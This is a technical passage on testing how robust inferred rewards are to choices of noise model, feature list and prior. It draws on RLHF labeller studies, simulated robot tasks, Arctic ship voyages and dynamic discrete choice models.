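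The team then inferred a reward under each model, planned with it, and scored the plan by the true reward. They called a plan near-optimal if its score was more than 90 per cent of the way from that of random driving to the best possible. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always produced near-optimal plans, though the regret model's plans usually scored slightly higher. With between about 18 and 90 comparisons, the regret model produced near-optimal plans more often.

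That understates the problem with summed reward, because the team had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help that model. Without them, its plans did worse than random driving. One cause is that adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the model's predictions for segments of equal length. If the true reward for each step is -1 and the analyst's fit happens to add 2, the inferred reward is +1 and the best plan is to never reach the goal. Knox and colleagues needed a stopgap fix for this before the model worked at all in games that end at a goal.

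They also prove that, with unlimited comparisons from people who follow the regret model, the analyst recovers a reward with the right optimal policies. This is not guaranteed when people compare summed reward. Suppose a person can take 0 for certain or toss a coin to win 11 or lose 10. The toss is worth taking, but would not be if the prize were 9. If she compares outcomes without error, she ranks winning above 0 and 0 above losing in both cases, so the analyst cannot tell from her answers whether she should take the toss.

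A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines what happens when an analyst assumes that people compare summed reward, but they actually answer by regret. The analyst can fit their answers perfectly with a reward equal to minus the regret of each step. For the walker, a minute towards home then scores 0 and a minute away scores −2, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that the woman doesn't mind walking, only walking the wrong way. In the original setting, this reward still ranks policies correctly because it differs from the true one by potential shaping and redistribution.

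### Changing the answers to fit the model

When a noise model doesn't fit people, an analyst can also try to influence them to match it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the van game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught all participants the same rewards, steered some towards one preference model and some towards another, and did not steer a control group.

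| Method | Model they aimed for | People steered / control | Did answers fit it better? | Did the inferred reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show each segment's score | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Show each segment's score | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Train people to compute the score | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, it got worse |
| Train people to compute the score | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
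| Train in one game, test in another | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Train in one game, test in another | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Reword the question | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | No clear change | Yes |
| Reword it, in a game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | No clear change | Yes |
| Reword it, in a game with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | No clear change | Mixed |

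The first method needs the true reward, so it is only a proof of concept. Under the third model in the table, change in expected return, a person gets credit for good luck. Buying a winning lottery ticket ranks above buying no ticket, whereas under the regret model buying the ticket was a mistake even though it won.

Rewording the question took the least effort of the methods, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe its effect as relatively small. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In the game with chance, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved answers significantly towards regret, although the team had designed it to favour change in expected return.

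Most groups had nine or ten people. The significance tests compare individual answers, and each group gave several hundred. Because one person's answers tend to resemble each other, the p-values probably overstate the certainty of the effects. The judgements about the inferred reward are qualitative readings of performance curves.

With that caution, two rows of the table are surprising. Training people in summed reward made their answers fit the model better but made the inferred reward worse, which the team attributes to the model's identifiability problems. Training people in regret and testing them in a new game did not change the fit but improved the inferred reward. The team suspects that computing regret tired those participants. It also notes that the untrained control group followed regret more closely than the group trained in summed reward followed summed reward. This supports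 the earlier finding in a second game, though mostly the same researchers ran both studies.

The wording results suggest a perturbation test that uses new answers instead of refitting old data. An analyst can ask the same comparisons in two wordings and infer a reward from each set of answers. If the target conclusion differs between the two rewards, it depends on how people understood the question.

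### People who are consistently wrong

The usual Boltzmann model treats each mistake as fresh bad luck. Take a commuter who has walked a slightly long route four days running. If the analyst already knows that he wants a short walk, the model still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, instead assume that a person picks a whole policy and keeps to it:

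P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the expected return of policy π. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but a person who picks a bad one will keep making the same mistakes. Each observed action narrows down which policy the person has, so the prediction for the fifth day shifts to the long route.

The test data were recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. Each model was given the game's goal as the reward and had to predict a player's next action. In all three kitchens, ordinary Boltzmann rationality did no better than random guessing. The new model did almost as well as a behaviour-cloning model trained on other people's games, even though the new model could learn a player's habits only from the current game, which lasted under three minutes.

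This is strong evidence about prediction, but Laidlaw and Dragan did not infer any rewards and left that to later work. They argue that a model that can't explain behaviour under a known reward can't recover an unknown one, and they expect their own model to do better. The first claim is too strong, since the logit model identifies the traveller's preferred route whenever the traveller takes it more than half the time, however poorly the model predicts single journeys. Good prediction also doesn't guarantee good inference, since the cloned model predicted well but contains no reward.

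In the earlier example of the traveller, an analyst who considered only w = 1 and w = 3 got odds of 400 to 1 on w = 3 from eight safe journeys in ten. If she switches to the policy distribution with β = 1, takes J to be the average reward per journey, and treats the two routes alike before considering the reward, the odds fall to about 1.8 to 1. Recording more journeys doesn't change the odds if 80 per cent are still safe, because the whole record now counts as a single choice of policy. The new odds are a great improvement if the traveller's true w is 1 and habit explains the rest.

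But the improvement depends on the scale of J. If J is the discounted total over future journeys, with a discount rate of 0.9 per journey, a long record gives odds of about 220 to 1 in favour of the wrong value. The new model therefore needs its own perturbation test that varies β, the discount rate and the weights given to policies before the reward is taken into account.

### Lowering β for suspect answers

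Both Boltzmann models use one β for everything a person does. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own:

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy. The threshold θ sets how high D must be before an answer loses weight, and k sets how sharply the weight drops.

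The researchers constructed the preference labels instead of collecting them from people. They took two existing sets of test questions about cognitive biases, paired a correct answer with a biased one for each question, and marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. A language model picked the biased answers for the smaller set. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can undo a bias that the researchers added, much like the simulated biases in the last section.

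On the larger set, a language model trained with the adjusted β gave the correct answer 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent before training and about 2 per cent after training with a fixed β. No fixed β could have helped much, because if three labels in four favour the biased answer, the best-fitting reward favours it too, and β affects only the size of the difference in reward. If β can differ between labels, the correct answer gets the higher reward only when the β on labels that favour it is more than three times the β on the others.

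The gain in accuracy therefore depends on how well the judge recognises each bias. For the 21 types of bias that it recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four that it recognised less than 55 per cent of the time, accuracy rose by at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues also chose k and θ using questions with known answers, which is reasonable for the gambler's fallacy, where there is a correct answer. But an analyst who wants to know how much a person cares about scenery has no correct answers to use. If she lets a judge discount the answers it labels irrational, the inferred reward will partly reflect the judge's values.

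### Whether participants want what they are told to want

The evidence for the regret model has a second possible explanation. A participant who judges by regret under the assigned reward gives exactly the same answers as one who judges by summed reward but scores each step at minus its regret. The second participant hasn't adopted the assigned reward and might simply dislike seeing a van go the wrong way. Because the comparisons can't separate the two, Knox and colleagues can attribute the pattern to the noise model only by assuming that people took on the reward they were taught. A private reward is unlikely to match regret everywhere, but a dislike of seeing the van go the wrong way would come fairly close.

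Knox and colleagues used practice games, dollar amounts and a comprehension test to get participants to adopt the assigned reward. But the dollars described the van's finances, not the participants' own, and participants could understand the reward without wanting it. Knox and colleagues also discarded people who preferred to hit a sheep. This removed those who strayed furthest from the assigned reward, so the remaining errors are probably milder than those of the full group.

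A better check is to assign different rewards to different people. Suppose an experimenter tells half the travellers in a group that avoiding a unit of risk is worth 1 minute, and the other half that it is worth 3. If everyone privately adds half a minute for safety, inference with a correct noise model will give estimates of 1.5 and 3.5 minutes. Both are higher than the assigned values, but the difference of 2 minutes shows that people followed the instructions. If people had ignored the instructions, the difference would be near zero.

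Even with full adoption, these games would differ from ordinary life, because the participants had a fixed reward with a handful of parts that had just been explained to them. A person choosing a job or a place to live may not know what she wants, or may change her mind while deciding, and the design removes that difficulty. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which Knox and colleagues expect to be less true where people lack expertise. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the differences between the preference models largely disappear in most training of language models, where people compare single responses rather than sequences of decisions.

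A noise model's failure in these experiments is a better guide to other settings than its success. If the model can't beat random guessing in a short cooking game with a known goal, an analyst has little reason to trust it where the goal is unknown. The experiments also suggest better alternatives to test, such as consistent mistakes, judgement by decisions instead of outcomes, and sensitivity to wording, but they don't measure how large these effects are in other people. The analyst would have to study the traveller to learn whether habit accounts for more than 60 per cent of the traveller's journeys.

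## Removing and adding features in recorded behaviour and robot tasks

Most of the tests so far changed the noise model. An analyst can also remove a feature and refit, or add one she had left out. With real behaviour she usually has no true reward to check the result against, so she needs to know beforehand how each change would affect the weights.

### Where the weight of an omitted feature goes

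Suppose the traveller makes many journeys between different places. The safe routes now differ in how much risk they avoid (x), how much scenery they add (z) and how many extra minutes they take (m). He takes the safe route when the following sum is positive:

wx + vz − m + e

Here e is a random error. Quiet roads tend to be prettier, so x and z are correlated. We can write z = δx + u, where δ is the extra scenery that comes, on average, with each unit of risk avoided, and u is the part of scenery that has nothing to do with x or m. Substituting this into the sum gives

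(w + δv)x − m + (e + vu)

An analyst who leaves out scenery will infer that the value of avoiding risk is w + δv, where δv is the omitted-feature bias. This result is exact for a probit model if u is normally distributed and the analyst fits the size of the noise. It is a good approximation for a logit model.

If w is 1.5, v is 2 and δ is 0.5, she estimates w as 2.5 and wrongly concludes that it exceeds 2. More journeys would make her more confident in this wrong conclusion. If safe routes were uglier on average, δ would be negative and she would underestimate w instead.

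The other part of scenery, vu, looks like noise to her. If e and u both have a standard deviation of 1, she fits noise with a standard deviation of √(1 + 4) = 2.24, so the traveller seems more than twice as erratic as he is. A low fitted β can therefore indicate that a feature is missing. But if scenery always came with safety in a fixed proportion, as on the riverside route, u would be zero and she couldn't tell from the fit that scenery was missing.

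### Redundant features and changes of unit

Adding a feature that duplicates another causes a different problem. Suppose the analyst counts both the busy roads and the pedestrian crossings that a route avoids, and the two counts are always equal. The data determine only the sum of the two weights, say 2.5. Many methods add a small penalty on the sum of squared weights (in effect a Gaussian prior). With the total fixed, this penalty is smallest when the weights are equal, so each is 1.25. Neither exceeds 2, although the traveller's preferences have not changed.

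Removing either feature then does not worsen the fit, because the other feature's weight adjusts to compensate. An analyst who tested them one at a time would conclude that both were dispensable, but removing both would make the fit much worse.

The penalty also makes the result depend on units. Suppose she counts both kerbs of each crossing, which doubles the second feature's values. The weights a and b must now satisfy a + 2b = 2.5, and the penalty is smallest at a = 0.5 and b = 1. The second feature accounts for 2 of the 2.5 minutes, up from 1.25, because a feature with larger values needs a smaller weight to have the same effect. Without a penalty, changing the units would not change the implied reward.

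Analysts often standardise features, dividing each by its standard deviation in the data, to avoid arbitrary units. Each weight then gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation change, so the same traveller would get a larger weight on risk in a sample where routes differ more in risk.

### High accuracy with the wrong features

A reward learned by a neural network can use a correlated feature in ways that are hard to see. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end. An agent trained on this game can confuse running to the right with getting the coin.

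In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) looked for such mistakes in three simulated robot tasks. They used a known true reward to generate 52,326 comparisons between pairs of movements, so they did not have to guess how people err. They fitted a neural-network reward to the comparisons and trained a robot to maximise it.

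| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Each learned reward also scored the poor policy trained on it above the good one, so the fault was in the reward, not the robot's training. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward used the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of its absolute value, so a spoon behind the patient's head scored better than one at the mouth.

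Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot's performance, which rose almost linearly with the number of inputs removed. Removing them did not help the feeding robot, because its reward used a relevant feature in the wrong form.

Tien and colleagues also hid a relevant feature, the food on the spoon, from the reward model. The feeding robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time when the model's inputs included the food and 4 per cent when they did not. Without the food, the learned reward put too much weight on the distance between spoon and mouth and on some irrelevant joint movements, much as one would expect from the omitted-feature formula. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food, so the missing feature interfered with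 learning the reward rather than with controlling the robot.

In the scratching task, performance improved drastically once the team added an indicator of whether the robot had just scratched successfully. More data, a larger network and the removal of irrelevant inputs had all failed to help. The network could in principle have worked out the indicator from its other inputs. An added feature can therefore change a result without containing new information, because it makes some rewards easier to learn.

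None of these faults showed up in the accuracy on new comparisons, because the comparisons used the same kind of movements as the training data. The measured distance between two rewards also depends on the data used. Adding noise to the simulated preferences moved the learned rewards closer to the true reward, by EPIC distance, on the training movements, but further from it on the movements of the trained robots. An analyst who refits a reward without a feature should compare the two rewards in the situations where she plans to use them.

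### Ships in the Arctic

*Does Latent Context Help?* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, 2026) infers rewards from 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic, recorded over nine shipping seasons. The sea is divided into hexagons about 7 kilometres wide, and at each step a ship stays put or moves to one of up to six neighbouring hexagons. The reward could depend on 20 features: five for wind, waves and ice, six for position and for the direction and distance to the destination, and nine for fixed attributes of the ship.

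They compared three kinds of reward. The first was a weighted sum of the features and the second was a neural network, both the same for all ships. The third also gave the network eight numbers specific to each ship, inferred from three of its other voyages. These numbers could in principle capture a hidden preference, such as tolerance for risk.

They scored each reward by the average log-probability it gave to the next moves of 41 ships it had not been trained on. Choosing at random among the available moves scores −1.90, which corresponds to a probability of 15 per cent. The linear reward scored −1.76 (17 per cent), the nonlinear one −1.49 (22 per cent) and the vessel-specific one −1.62 (20 per cent). Someone who compared only the linear and vessel-specific rewards would have credited the vessel-specific context with an improvement that came entirely from the neural network.

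The team then removed the nine ship attributes and refitted all three. They had preregistered the hypothesis that the vessel-specific context might make up for the missing information. The table gives the scores with every decision weighted equally and with every ship weighted equally.

| Reward | By decision, 20 features | By decision, 11 features | By ship, 20 features | By ship, 11 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
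| Linear | −1.757 | −1.896 | −1.852 | −2.083 |
| Nonlinear | −1.492 | −1.447 | −1.441 | −1.383 |
| Nonlinear with vessel context | −1.620 | −1.573 | −1.621 | −1.566 |

The hypothesis failed. The vessel-specific reward trailed the shared nonlinear one by 0.13 per decision both with and without the attributes. Both nonlinear rewards predicted slightly better without them, but the improvement was smaller than the largest standard deviation between random seeds (0.063).

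### Differences between ships or between routes

The vessel-specific context failed even though the ships behaved differently. A ship's identity accounted for 33 per cent of the variance in measures such as speed and straightness of course, but Vaidheeswaran and colleagues argue that this mostly reflects the routes the ships sailed. On a subset of 330 voyages, the variance in speed between ships was 3.66 times the variance within ships. The ratio fell to 0.44 after the researchers subtracted each route's average.

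This is omitted-feature bias again, because the effect of the route appears as a difference between ships. But the adjustment may overcorrect. The subset had 82 routes, with only about four voyages each. If one ship made most of the voyages on a route, subtracting the route's average also removes the effect of that ship's own habits.

Speed was also the only measure that differed strongly between ships, but the model has no action for choosing a speed, so none of the three rewards could have reflected a captain's preference for going fast.

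The team tested whether their method could find hidden preferences by creating artificial ships that preferred either northern or southern waters. Even when this preference was strongest, a predictor that knew each ship's type gained only 0.031 per decision over one that did not, because the preference affected the choice of move in relatively few places. In a second test, with artificial ships that favoured certain compass directions, the gain from knowing the type was 0.133, but the vessel-specific model still could not tell the types apart. These checks used one random seed and ten test ships, but they suggest that the method would probably have missed a hidden preference among the real captains.

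### Attributes that never change during a voyage

The study's main methodological lesson is that, in a linear reward, a ship's length has no effect on action probabilities if the voyage has a fixed number of steps. The length is the same throughout the voyage, so it adds the same constant c to the reward at every step. With n steps remaining, it adds cn to the value of every available action. Action probabilities depend only on the differences between these values, so c cancels.

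The traveller's age adds the same amount to the safe route and the fast one, so the analyst cannot infer its weight from his choices. If she removes age and w stays the same, she learns nothing about robustness, because w could not have changed.

She can give the attribute a chance to matter by combining it with something that varies. For example, the product of a ship's ice rating and the ice thickness lets a linear reward represent that strengthened ships avoid ice less. A neural network can form such combinations itself, so removing the attributes did test whether the two nonlinear rewards relied on them.

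However, the linear reward's score changed from −1.757 to −1.896, which is about chance level. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues do not explain this. They state that the constant still cancels when the voyage ends on arrival and the value of the destination is fixed at zero, but it need not cancel in that case, because a constant per step cancels only between paths of equal length, as with the segments in the van game. If one route takes 3 steps and another takes 5, a constant of −1 per step multiplies the odds in favour of the shorter route by e², or about 7.

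The ship attributes may therefore have let the linear reward penalise each step by a different amount for each ship. Losing that penalty could explain the drop in the score, though the study did not test this. An analyst who expects a feature to cancel should check the algebra under her own model's rule for ending an episode.

### Prediction, routes and transfer

A feature's apparent importance can also depend on how the analyst scores the reward. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues used two measures besides prediction, both with all 20 features. They generated complete routes from each reward and compared them with the real ones. They also held each reward fixed, trained a new simulated ship to maximise it, and counted how often the ship reached its destination.

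| Reward | Score for predicting the next move | Length of generated routes (real = 1) | New ship reaches its destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −1.76 | 0.77 | 17.5% |
| Nonlinear | −1.49 | 12 to 14 | 59.1% |
| Nonlinear with vessel context | −1.62 | 12 to 14 | 59.2% |

The linear reward was the worst at predicting single moves but gave by far the most realistic routes. The routes generated by the nonlinear rewards were more than ten times the correct length. However, a newly trained ship reached its destination far more often with a nonlinear reward than with the linear one. A ship moving at random arrived 8.9 per cent of the time.

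With the linear reward, the arrival rate rose to 38.5 per cent during training and then fell by more than half, because the ship learned that staying in favourable waters earned more reward than arriving. In the six examples the team plotted, even the linear reward's realistic routes followed the right corridor but did not stop at the destination.

The details of the method mattered more than the vessel-specific context. With a version of the nonlinear method that separates the reward from potential shaping, the new ship reached its destination 81 per cent of the time. The reward from the original software for the vessel-specific method predicted moves better than any other, at −1.29, but with it the new ship reached its destination 35 per cent of the time on average, and the rate varied widely between seeds.

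The analyst should therefore choose a measure that fits the conclusion she wants to draw before she removes any features. The table of removal results covers only prediction, so it does not show whether the ship attributes affect how realistic complete routes are or how a newly trained ship behaves.

### Corrections that no known feature explains

A robot can look for missing features while it works with a person. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) used a robot arm that carries a cup while a person pushes the arm to correct its path. The robot infers β together with the feature weights. If none of the weights it considers make the person's behaviour look sensible, the inferred β is low for all of them.

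Since β trades off against the size of the weights, the team fixed that size to make values of β comparable. In one example, the robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. A simulated demonstration that kept the cup close to the table gave a high β and the correct weights. A real person's less tidy demonstration of this gave a somewhat lower β. When a simulated demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, which was not one of the robot's features, the posterior lay at the lowest values of β and was spread almost evenly over all weights.

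For a single push, the robot uses a quicker estimate:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the push, u\* is the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the known features, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is how much the person dislikes effort. Suppose the robot knows only about distance from the table, and the person pushes with a force of 1 downwards and 4 sideways. A downward push of 1 would have been enough, so the difference in the brackets is 17 − 1 = 16. If the person instead pushes 4 downwards and 1 sideways, the difference is 17 − 16 = 1, so β̂ is 16 times higher. The lower β̂ for the mostly sideways push suggests that the person was trying to correct something other than distance from the table.

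The robot then changes its weights only to the extent that its features seem to explain the correction. The team calibrated this using pushes from people they had told what to correct. In their example, a person pushes the arm to keep the cup upright, but the robot has no feature for this. A robot with a fixed β wrongly changes its weight on distance from the table and starts to move erratically, which is another case of omitted-feature bias. The robot that estimates β largely avoids this, though it still doesn't learn to keep the cup upright.

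A low β̂ may also mean that the person is clumsy. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that the robot may have the right feature but have learned it badly. If a vase always stood on the laptop during training, the robot may be unable to tell which of the two to avoid once someone moves the laptop. They warn that adding a feature every time β̂ is low would make the feature list grow without limit and create new spurious correlations, so they propose first checking whether an existing feature can be adapted to the new arrangement.

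A high β̂ doesn't prove that the feature list is complete either. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the known features may explain a correction fairly well even when the person wanted something else, and that this is more likely with a more flexible model. Only the part of a missing feature that is unrelated to the known ones lowers β, as with vu in the traveller's journeys.

### Teaching the robot a feature

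When a low β̂ suggests that a feature is missing, the person can teach it to the robot. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which she moves the robot's arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to a spot farther away. A neural network learns a feature whose value falls along each of these movements. The robot adds this feature to its list and uses the person's original correction to set the feature's weight.

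The team tested this by leaving out one of three features at a time: distance from the laptop, the table or a person. The true reward gave equal weight to the missing feature and one known feature, and none to a second known feature. They compared the method with a neural network that learned a reward from full demonstrations, using the known features and the positions of the arm and objects as inputs. With expert teachers, the reward that included the taught feature was closer to the true reward than the network's was, for every amount of data tested (p < 0.0001).

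Twelve novices then taught the same features in a simulator. The resulting rewards still beat those of the neural network when only one feature was missing, even though the network had learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. But when the robot started with no features and novices had to teach them all, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. All twelve novices had technical backgrounds, and experts still provided the corrections and demonstrations that set the weights.

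The results show that teaching a feature can work better than letting a network find it. The team did not compare the same model with and without the added feature, so the results don't show how much the feature itself improved the reward. An analyst running a perturbation test needs that comparison, with the same data and noise model in both fits.

### Automated feature selection

Bobu and colleagues describe several algorithms that choose the features from demonstrations. One by Choi and Kim infers the features and the reward together in a Bayesian model. Others build logical combinations of simple features, or train decision trees to tell expert behaviour from other behaviour. Another uses principal component analysis to compress the raw measurements into the few directions in which the demonstrations vary most.

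These methods save work, but they still choose from what someone has measured, and some need a carefully designed list of features to start from. Compression can also discard important features. A person who cares a lot about keeping a cup upright will hardly ever tilt it, so the cup's angle varies little in her demonstrations and the algorithm may drop that feature.

Selection also makes the result look more certain than it is. If two features are strongly correlated, a small change in the data can determine which one the algorithm keeps, and nothing in the final model shows that the other would have done almost as well. The analyst can rerun the selection on resampled data and count how often each feature is selected.

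### Removal, enrichment and unmeasured features

Removing a feature is the easier test, because the analyst already has the data. If the target conclusion changes, the feature may be a real part of the reward whose weight has shifted onto correlated features, in which case she should keep it and trust the larger model. If the conclusion doesn't change, she needs to check that no redundant feature took its place and that the model could have used the feature at all. Removing correlated features as a group addresses the problem of redundancy.

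Adding a feature (enrichment) tests whether a weight included the effect of an omitted feature. If the traveller's w falls from 2.5 to 1.5 when the analyst adds scenery, the old value included 1 minute's worth of scenery for each unit of risk avoided. If w stays the same, δv is close to zero, so either scenery is unrelated to safety in these data or he doesn't care about it. If the estimate of w becomes very uncertain, the data cannot separate the effects of the two features.

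Neither test can be applied to a feature that nobody measured. The analyst can only work out how strong its effect would have to be to overturn the conclusion. With an estimate of 2.5, the conclusion that w exceeds 2 holds as long as δv is below 0.5. If an unmeasured feature rises by half a unit for each unit of risk avoided, the conclusion fails if he values that feature at 1 minute a unit or more. The fitted noise limits the size of the unrelated part, vu, but not the size of δv.

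Vaidheeswaran and colleagues mention schedule pressure as one way ships differ, but none of their 20 features records it. A captain who is running late may cut through ice he would otherwise avoid, and the inferred reward would then understate how much he dislikes ice. Testing this would require the ships' delivery deadlines.

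## Changing the prior over rewards

After choosing a noise model and a list of features, an analyst still has to choose a prior, which specifies the weights she considers plausible before seeing any behaviour. She can test this choice like the others, by refitting with a different one. Observing more behaviour reduces the prior's influence on some conclusions, but its influence on others never fades.

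### What the common priors favour

Oh and Iyengar (2019), in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a uniform prior for an analyst who knows only the range of the reward, and a Gaussian or Laplace prior for one who expects rewards close to particular values.

Gaussian and Laplace priors centred on zero both favour small weights, but they divide credit between features differently. Suppose the traveller's safe route avoids one unit of risk and has two units of scenery, and his choices imply that w + 2v = 3.39. Under a Gaussian prior, the most probable weights are w = 0.68 and v = 1.36. Under a Laplace prior they are w = 0 and v = 1.69, so an analyst who reported them would say that the traveller doesn't care about safety. A Gaussian prior penalises one large weight more than several moderate ones with the same total, whereas a Laplace prior penalises only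 the total, so it puts all the weight on the feature that explains most per unit of weight. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the earliest maximum-margin method, which amounts to using a Laplace prior, therefore assumes that few rewards differ from zero.

A Beta prior suits rewards between 0 and 1. It is uniform when both parameters are 1. When both are one half, it puts 41 per cent of its probability within 0.1 of 0 or 1, compared with 20 per cent for the uniform prior. The second setting would fit a task in which most places are either goals or worthless.

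*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) uses a Dirichlet prior, under which the rewards of all states are positive and add up to 1. This fixes the scale of the reward, so β alone determines how reliably the demonstrator acts on it. The paper also uses a hierarchical prior, whose parameters are inferred from several demonstrators or tasks together. This prior favours similar rewards across them, and the data help determine how strongly.

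### A flat prior is flat over one thing only

A prior that is uniform over weights is usually not uniform over policies. Suppose the traveller has three routes. Compared with the fast route, the middle one avoids 1 unit of risk and takes 2 minutes longer, and the safest avoids 2 units and takes 5 minutes longer. The fast route is best if w is below 2, the middle route if w is between 2 and 3, and the safest if w is above 3. If the analyst's prior is uniform over w from 0 to 10, she starts out 70 per cent sure that the safest route is best and gives the middle one only 10 per cent.

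Under that prior, the target conclusion that w exceeds 2 has a probability of 80 per cent. If she ends the range at 4 instead of 10, the probability falls to 50 per cent. Another common convention, used in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017), requires the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1. If the traveller's weight on avoiding risk is t and his weight on minutes is −(1 − t), then w is t/(1 − t), which exceeds 2 only when t is above two thirds. With t uniform between 0 and 1, the prior probability of the conclusion is 33 per cent.

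Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf start from policies instead, which they consider more natural than assuming a Boltzmann formula. The analyst puts a prior on the demonstrator's policy and another on how far that policy falls short of the best one, and together these imply a distribution over rewards. If she assumes that the traveller acts optimally and gives each of the three routes a probability of one third, the prior probability that w exceeds 2 becomes 67 per cent. But she must still choose how to spread probability among the rewards that make the same policy optimal. For the safest route, that means choosing a distribution for w above 3.

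### The part of the prior that data cannot revise

When the data bear on a conclusion, the prior's effect on it shrinks as data accumulate. In the earlier example of the traveller's two routes, the logit model has β = 1. If the traveller takes the safe route on eight of ten journeys, the most probable w is 2.29 under a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 3.24 if the prior mean is 3. After 800 safe choices in 1,000 journeys, the two values are 3.37 and 3.38.

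The prior keeps its influence when two rewards predict the same behaviour. Let R₁ and R₂ be two such rewards and D any record of behaviour. By Bayes' theorem,

P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = [P(D | R₁) / P(D | R₂)] × [P(R₁) / P(R₂)]

= P(R₁) / P(R₂), because P(D | R₁) = P(D | R₂)

The odds between the two rewards after any amount of data are the odds the analyst began with.

If the traveller's safe route also has the river, with one unit of scenery, the analyst would learn only that w + v = 3.39 from unlimited data. If her priors for w and v are Gaussian with means 2 and 0 and standard deviation 1, her posterior probability that w exceeds 2 is then 84 per cent. It would be 61 per cent if her prior mean for v were 1, and 33 per cent if it were 2. Her beliefs about w change as she watches him, which can make the data look more informative about w than they are, because observation never changes her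 beliefs about how a given total divides between w and v.

A hierarchical prior can help, but only if some of the other demonstrators faced different choices. Data from a thousand travellers on the same riverside route would show how w + v varies between people, but not how the sum divides between w and v. If half of them had a safe route with no view, the analyst could learn the usual value of w from that half and apply it to the rest, but she would be assuming that the two halves want similar things.

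If a demonstrator never errs, even the strength of a single preference comes from the prior. Suppose the traveller always takes the safe route and the analyst assumes that he is perfectly rational. Every w above 2 then has likelihood 1 and every w below 2 has likelihood 0, so her posterior is her prior with the part below 2 cut off. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) illustrates this for a Gaussian prior. The probability that w exceeds 3 is 88 per cent if her prior was uniform from 0 to 10, and 50 per cent if it was uniform from 0 to 4. Observing more of these journeys changes neither figure.

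### Fixing a reward at zero

Economists use dynamic discrete choice models to infer preferences from sequences of choices. The usual version has the same choice probabilities as a Boltzmann model, except that its values account for future random variation in the person's choices. To get a unique answer, economists often assume a value, typically zero, for the reward of one action in every state. Rawat and Rust explain that with |S| states and |A| actions there are |S||A| rewards, but only |S|(|A| − 1) choice probabilities are free to vary, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. Fixing one reward per state makes the number of unknown rewards equal the number of free probabilities.

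Such a normalisation is a prior with zero standard deviation. A Gaussian prior on the reward with mean zero and a very small standard deviation would have almost the same effect, but readers would recognise it as an assumption.

Suppose a woman decides each month whether to own a bicycle. Buying one costs her 100, a month of riding is worth 10 to her, selling the bicycle brings in 50, and going without is worth 0. She discounts at 0.9 a month. An analyst who knows β and the discount rate sets the reward to zero for any choice that leaves her without a bicycle next month, including selling one. The rewards that then fit her behaviour are −55 for buying and 5 for a month of riding, which is half its true value. They fit perfectly because they differ from the true rewards by potential shaping, with a potential of 50 for being an owner.

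Rawat and Rust call this kind of assumption "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model still fits perfectly, but the inferred rewards are wrong and predictions about a changed environment may also be wrong. They cite work by Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues showing that some predictions about behaviour and welfare can be sensitive to the normalisation, while other important classes of predictions are not.

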